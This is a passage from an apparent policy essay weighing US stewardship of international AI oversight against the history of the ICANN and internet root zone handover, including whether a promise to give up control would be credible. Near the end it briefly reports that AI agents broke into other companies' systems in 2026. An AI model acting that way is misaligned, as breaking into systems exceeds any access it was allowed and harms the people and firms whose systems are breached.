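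Speed strengthens the argument for US stewardship. The US government took sixteen months to get from Clinton's 1997 order to an agreement with ICANN, while the UN summits took almost two years to produce the Internet Governance Forum. Developers will release many new models in the ten months between the first and second sessions of the Global Dialogue.

Expertise also favors US stewardship. Many of the people who understand frontier models already work in the United States, some of them on testing methods for the government. Evaluators need to know something about weapons to judge whether a model would help someone build one, and American agencies hold weapons secrets that they would never give to a large international staff. The US government is also the only one that could bargain with China on behalf of most of the leading developers.

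These are strong reasons to start with American rules instead of waiting for the world to agree, but they are much weaker evidence that Washington would write good ones. It has been able to regulate these companies for years, yet by late 2026 its main agreement with them was not legally binding. Kratsios regards a focus on risk as the problem with international forums, so he would probably not want an American body to specialise in it. Most of these advantages would also exist if the United States passed a law covering only its own companies.

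### Would anyone believe a promise to let go?

The United States could try to meet foreign objections as it did in 1998, by setting up a private overseer and promising to give up its own role later. Other governments would have to judge whether it would still want to keep that promise when the time came.

The US government kept its promise to give up oversight of the internet's root zone, but sixteen years late and only once it judged ICANN ready. A similar condition for AI, such as requiring that the technology be safe first, could postpone a handover indefinitely.

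Washington also gave up little in 2016 when it kept its promise to hand over stewardship of the internet's naming system. Suppose it promised in 2027 to give up control of an AI oversight body in ten years. If AI had become very powerful by then, the body would hold the secrets of the world's most valuable companies and perhaps be able to delay their products, so a president would have strong reason to keep control of it. Other countries could expect Washington to keep the promise mainly if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, when giving up control would be easy but they would care much less about the handover.

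American policy on AI has been less steady than its policy on the internet's root, which lasted eighteen years through changes of party. Between 2023 and 2026 the US government went from signalling cooperation to rejecting global governance, and one administration scrapped its predecessor's chip export rules. A president cannot bind the next one. NTIA asked the public whether to reverse the root transfer even after it was complete.

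Washington gave up its oversight of ICANN by letting a contract lapse, but it would also have no such contract to end in AI. Even if an AI overseer became fully independent formally, the companies it oversaw would still have to obey Congress and the Pentagon.

Congress could make such a promise more believable by writing an end date into law. Placing the body outside the United States and giving foreign members votes from the first day, instead of after a transition, could also help. Raustiala's account of 2016, in which a dominant state protects its preferred order by limiting its own power, gives Washington a selfish reason to do some of this. But Washington would have to accept the limits while it was ahead, when it has the least obvious need of them. Kratsios described international efforts on AI as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination", which rules out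 a deal of this kind.

Competition could partly replace a US promise of restraint. If Washington abused its position, foreign customers could move to Chinese or other suppliers, and American companies would lobby hard to prevent that. This would limit how badly the government could treat buyers, at least where they had a choice, but it would not protect anyone from the models themselves. The agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 could do so whether or not their victims were customers. A country that had stopped buying American AI would therefore still be exposed to an accident in an American laboratory, with no say in how that laboratory was run.
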